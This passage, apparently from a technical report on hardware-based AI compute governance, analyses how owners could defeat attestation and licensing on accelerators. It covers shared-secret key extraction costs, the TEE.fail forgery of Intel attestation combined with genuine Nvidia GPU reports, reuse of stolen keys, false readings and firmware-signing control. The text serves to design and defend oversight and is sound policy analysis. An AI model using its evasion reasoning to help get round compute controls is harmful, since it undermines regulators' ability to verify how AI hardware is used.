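When the regulator requires both signatures, the attacker must break both blocks, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. When either signature is enough, the attacker must break at least one block, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Splitting the keys therefore improves security only if the regulator requires more than one of them. Giving the location key to one block and the usage key to another does not help if an attacker can break the rules with a false location report alone.

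The 1% also depends on the blocks failing independently, which is unlikely if they use the same masking design. Let c be the chance that the attacker finds a flaw common to both, and p the chance of breaking each block separately if there is no such flaw. The chance of breaking both is then

c + (1 − c)p²

To keep each block's total risk at 10%, p has to fall as c rises:

| Chance of a shared flaw (c) | Chance of breaking both blocks |
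|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a flaw shared by both blocks nearly doubles the risk. If all the risk comes from shared flaws, the second block does not reduce it.

### The cost of attacking many chips

The danger of putting keys in one block also depends on whether each chip has its own secret. An attacker usually pays a fixed cost to develop an attack and then a further cost for each chip. Suppose, again as an illustration, that development costs $2 million and extracting a key costs $5,000 per chip. If the chips share a secret, the attacker extracts it once and then spends $50 on each chip:

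| Number of chips | Total cost if each chip has its own key | Cost per chip | Total cost if the chips share a secret | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7 million | $7,000 | $2.06 million | $2,055 |
| 10,000 | $52 million | $5,200 | $2.51 million | $251 |
| 100,000 | $502 million | $5,020 | $7.01 million | $70 |

If evading the rules is worth $4,000 per chip and each chip has its own key, extracting a key always costs more than it earns. If the chips share a secret, the attack pays once it covers 508 chips. Caliptra's class-wide obfuscation key would come close to the shared-secret case, although the attacker would also have to pay to read each chip's fuses, which might cost well over $50.

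Masking mainly increases the work needed to attack each chip, because the attacker must collect more traces from it. At 1.8 milliseconds per P-384 signature, Caliptra could produce 10,000 signatures in 18 seconds, ten million in five hours and a billion in three weeks. Repeating a three-week attack on each of 100,000 chips would be a huge undertaking, but if the chips shared a secret, the attacker would need to extract it only once, and three weeks would be little obstacle. Much of the benefit of masking is therefore lost when chips share a secret.

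Ansari makes a similar argument about invasive attacks. A state laboratory could edit or probe the circuits of a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. Petrie and Aarne describe the opposite danger, a shared secret, in a scheme where an accelerator cannot run without encrypted firmware. An attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware just once could unlock every device, and a single disloyal employee could leak it.

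### What TEE.fail showed

An attack disclosed in October 2025 tests the argument for one block on real products. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attack extracted attestation keys from recent server processors. The attack targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in a processor that make confidential computing possible.

Researchers recorded encrypted data travelling between a processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The encryption was deterministic, so repeated data produced repeated patterns that revealed information about secrets. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign reports claiming that any software was running under Intel's protection, even when it wasn't.

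The attack on Intel's processor also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer who wants to use a GPU confidentially checks two reports, one from the processor covering the customer's virtual machine and one from the GPU covering the GPU itself. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running the work without protection. They do not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

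Two signatures did not help here because they did not prove that the two devices were working together. A governance scheme with two roots of trust would need each to confirm that it was attached to the other. Otherwise an owner could break one and use a genuine signature from a device elsewhere in place of the other's.

TEE.fail strengthens the argument for keeping keys in a dedicated block, but it also shows why other protections should not all depend on that block. The attack worked because secrets passed through memory outside the processor. Caliptra keeps its keys in registers inside the chip, where this kind of attack could not reach them. But Intel's attestation also depended on what Chuang and colleagues call "a single source of trust", and losing one key undermined everything that relied on it.

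It also shows that the cost example relies on an unstated assumption that each key can stand for only one chip. Without that limit, separate keys don't raise the cost of cheating on many chips. If a service accepts any machine with a valid Intel key, a cheater might use one stolen key to vouch for a thousand machines. A regulator could prevent this with a register of chips. It could then investigate if reports signed with one key came from two places, or listed more computation than one chip can perform.

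Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says Intel's protection is still not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD does not plan a fix. This is reasonable if the data-center operator keeps attackers out of the building, but not if the rules are meant to restrain the operator.

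After the disclosure, some services began checking whether a machine was in a known, secure data center. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind WireTap, an earlier attack on Intel's protection, similarly recommended "requiring further permissions" before trusting a machine. All these measures use evidence that a thief cannot get from the chip's key alone.

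### Alternatives to relying on one block

Designers and regulators have several ways to reduce their dependence on one block:

| Alternative | Objection it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each function, in one block | One leaked key exposes every function | More certificates to issue and check |
| Two roots of trust from different designers | One flaw exposes everything, or affects every manufacturer | A second design, evaluation and supply chain, and more ways for an honest chip to fail |
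| Signatures that need several devices or organizations | One stolen key is enough | Coordination, delay and possible deadlock |
| Keys tied to measured firmware | A key stolen through a firmware flaw stays useful | New certificates and approval lists after each update |
| Checks that do not rely on the chip | An owner can bypass the block | Inspectors and meters, with less precise results |

#### Separate keys in one block

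Using a separate key for each function is the easiest improvement. A regulator could revoke a leaked location key without revoking the usage key, and each key would sign fewer messages, so an attacker could collect fewer traces from it. In Caliptra, however, these keys would probably all be derived from the runtime alias CDI, so they would not be independent.

Hardware can separate functions more firmly. Caliptra's drive-encryption feature, OCP L.O.C.K., has its own slots in the key vault, and CHIPS Alliance says hardware rules should keep a flaw in the feature from affecting the other slots. Attacker-controlled firmware could still create and release a new drive key, but that would not reveal data written earlier under other keys. Signing keys would benefit less from this separation, because a regulator would worry mainly about new false statements the firmware could sign.

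#### Two roots of trust from different designers

A second design is the best protection against common-mode failure, but only if it differs enough from the first. Caliptra and OpenTitan are less independent than they appear because they share some circuit blocks. Their ECDSA signing differs more, but both use scalar blinding and randomized point coordinates, so a new attack that defeated those techniques could threaten both.

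Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. With three processors, the device could act on whichever result at least two of them produced. They warn that an extra processor could make sabotage easier, because one compromised processor might be able to stop the chip from working.

Two roots of trust could also help rival states that do not trust each other's designers or factories. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a device that all parties trusted would have to be fully open source, auditable and resistant to tampering by states. If each state supplied its own root of trust and the agreement required both signatures, each would need to trust only its own. Either state could then stop the chips by withholding its signature.

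#### Splitting a key between devices

Instead of requiring two complete signatures, a designer can split one private key so that no single device ever holds it. Schnorr signatures, which are related to ECDSA, show how this works. The signer computes

s = k + c·d mod n

where d is the private key, k is a fresh secret number and c is a public number that depends on the message. Suppose n is 13, d is 11, k is 5 and c is 6. One device would compute 5 + 6 × 11 = 71, which is 6 modulo 13.

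Two devices can compute the same result without either holding d or k. The first holds 7 as its share of d and 2 as its share of k, and computes 2 + 6 × 7 = 44, or 5 modulo 13. The second holds 4 and 3, and computes 3 + 6 × 4 = 27, or 1 modulo 13. The two results add up to 6. This is the same idea as arithmetic masking, except that the shares are in different devices.

In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built a security module from more than a hundred off-the-shelf security chips that jointly generate keys, decrypt and sign. The module stays secure even if several chips are faulty or malicious. Its size would make it more suitable for protecting a regulator's licence-signing key than for protecting a key on every accelerator.

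Splitting keys on the accelerator would be harder with the algorithms Caliptra uses. An ECDSA signature uses the inverse of a secret nonce, k, which the devices cannot compute by simply adding their separate results. In ML-DSA, the devices would have to check together that z, a part of the signature, was small enough before releasing it. Even with the key split, the owner could send both devices false readings and have them sign the result.

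#### Keys tied to firmware

Caliptra's alias keys already work this way, so a firmware update can make a stolen runtime key useless. This protection depends on the permanent secret staying safe. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives a key for each firmware version, and could then forge reports for any version.

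#### Checks that do not rely on the chip

Only outside checks address every kind of bypass, because they can reveal false readings and substituted chips even when every key is safe. Ansari rates on-site inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity use as possible today. Ten thousand accelerators drawing 1,200 watts each would use 12 megawatts at full load, so electricity records could reveal that an owner had falsely reported most of them as idle.

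These outside checks are less precise than a signed report, and are better at catching large discrepancies than at confirming exact totals. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Software that classifies workloads by their power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

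### Who controls the firmware signatures

None of these key arrangements gives much protection if the wrong organization can sign the firmware. Someone who can sign Caliptra's firmware can make a genuine chip sign false statements with its own keys, without extracting them.

Keys tied to measured firmware limit this danger for reports, but only if the regulator keeps its own list of approved measurements instead of accepting any firmware the chipmaker has signed. Because Caliptra's firmware is public, a regulator could build it from source and calculate the expected measurement, provided the build always produces identical files. The list does not help with licence checks, because firmware that ignores licences will keep running whether or not the regulator has approved it.

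Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and the vendor can revoke a compromised key and use another. CHIPS Alliance lets chipmakers switch off Caliptra's protection against old firmware if another part of the machine provides it. That setting affects the measurements in the chip's certificate, so a regulator can reject chips that have Caliptra's protection switched off.

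A chipmaker could give a regulator control by burning a hash of the regulator's public key into the fuses meant for the hash of the owner's key. Caliptra would then refuse to start any firmware that the regulator had not signed. But the owner would lose its protection against unwanted changes by the vendor, and the regulator could block a security fix for every chip by refusing to sign it.

Petrie and Aarne would divide this power by requiring approval from k of n organizations. A harmful update then needs k dishonest signers, while n − k + 1 organizations can block a useful one:

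| Rule | Signers needed for a harmful update | Organizations that can block a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every signature gives the most protection against a harmful update, but lets one government delay an urgent repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within fixed limits. They would also let an update change the rules for approving later updates. Such an update needs an especially high threshold, because a group that briefly gained enough votes could use it to keep control permanently.

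Caliptra's ROM checks for one owner's signature, not signatures from a quorum. Several governments could split the owner's key and sign jointly, or the project could change the ROM to require a quorum. Only chips made after that change would have the new ROM.
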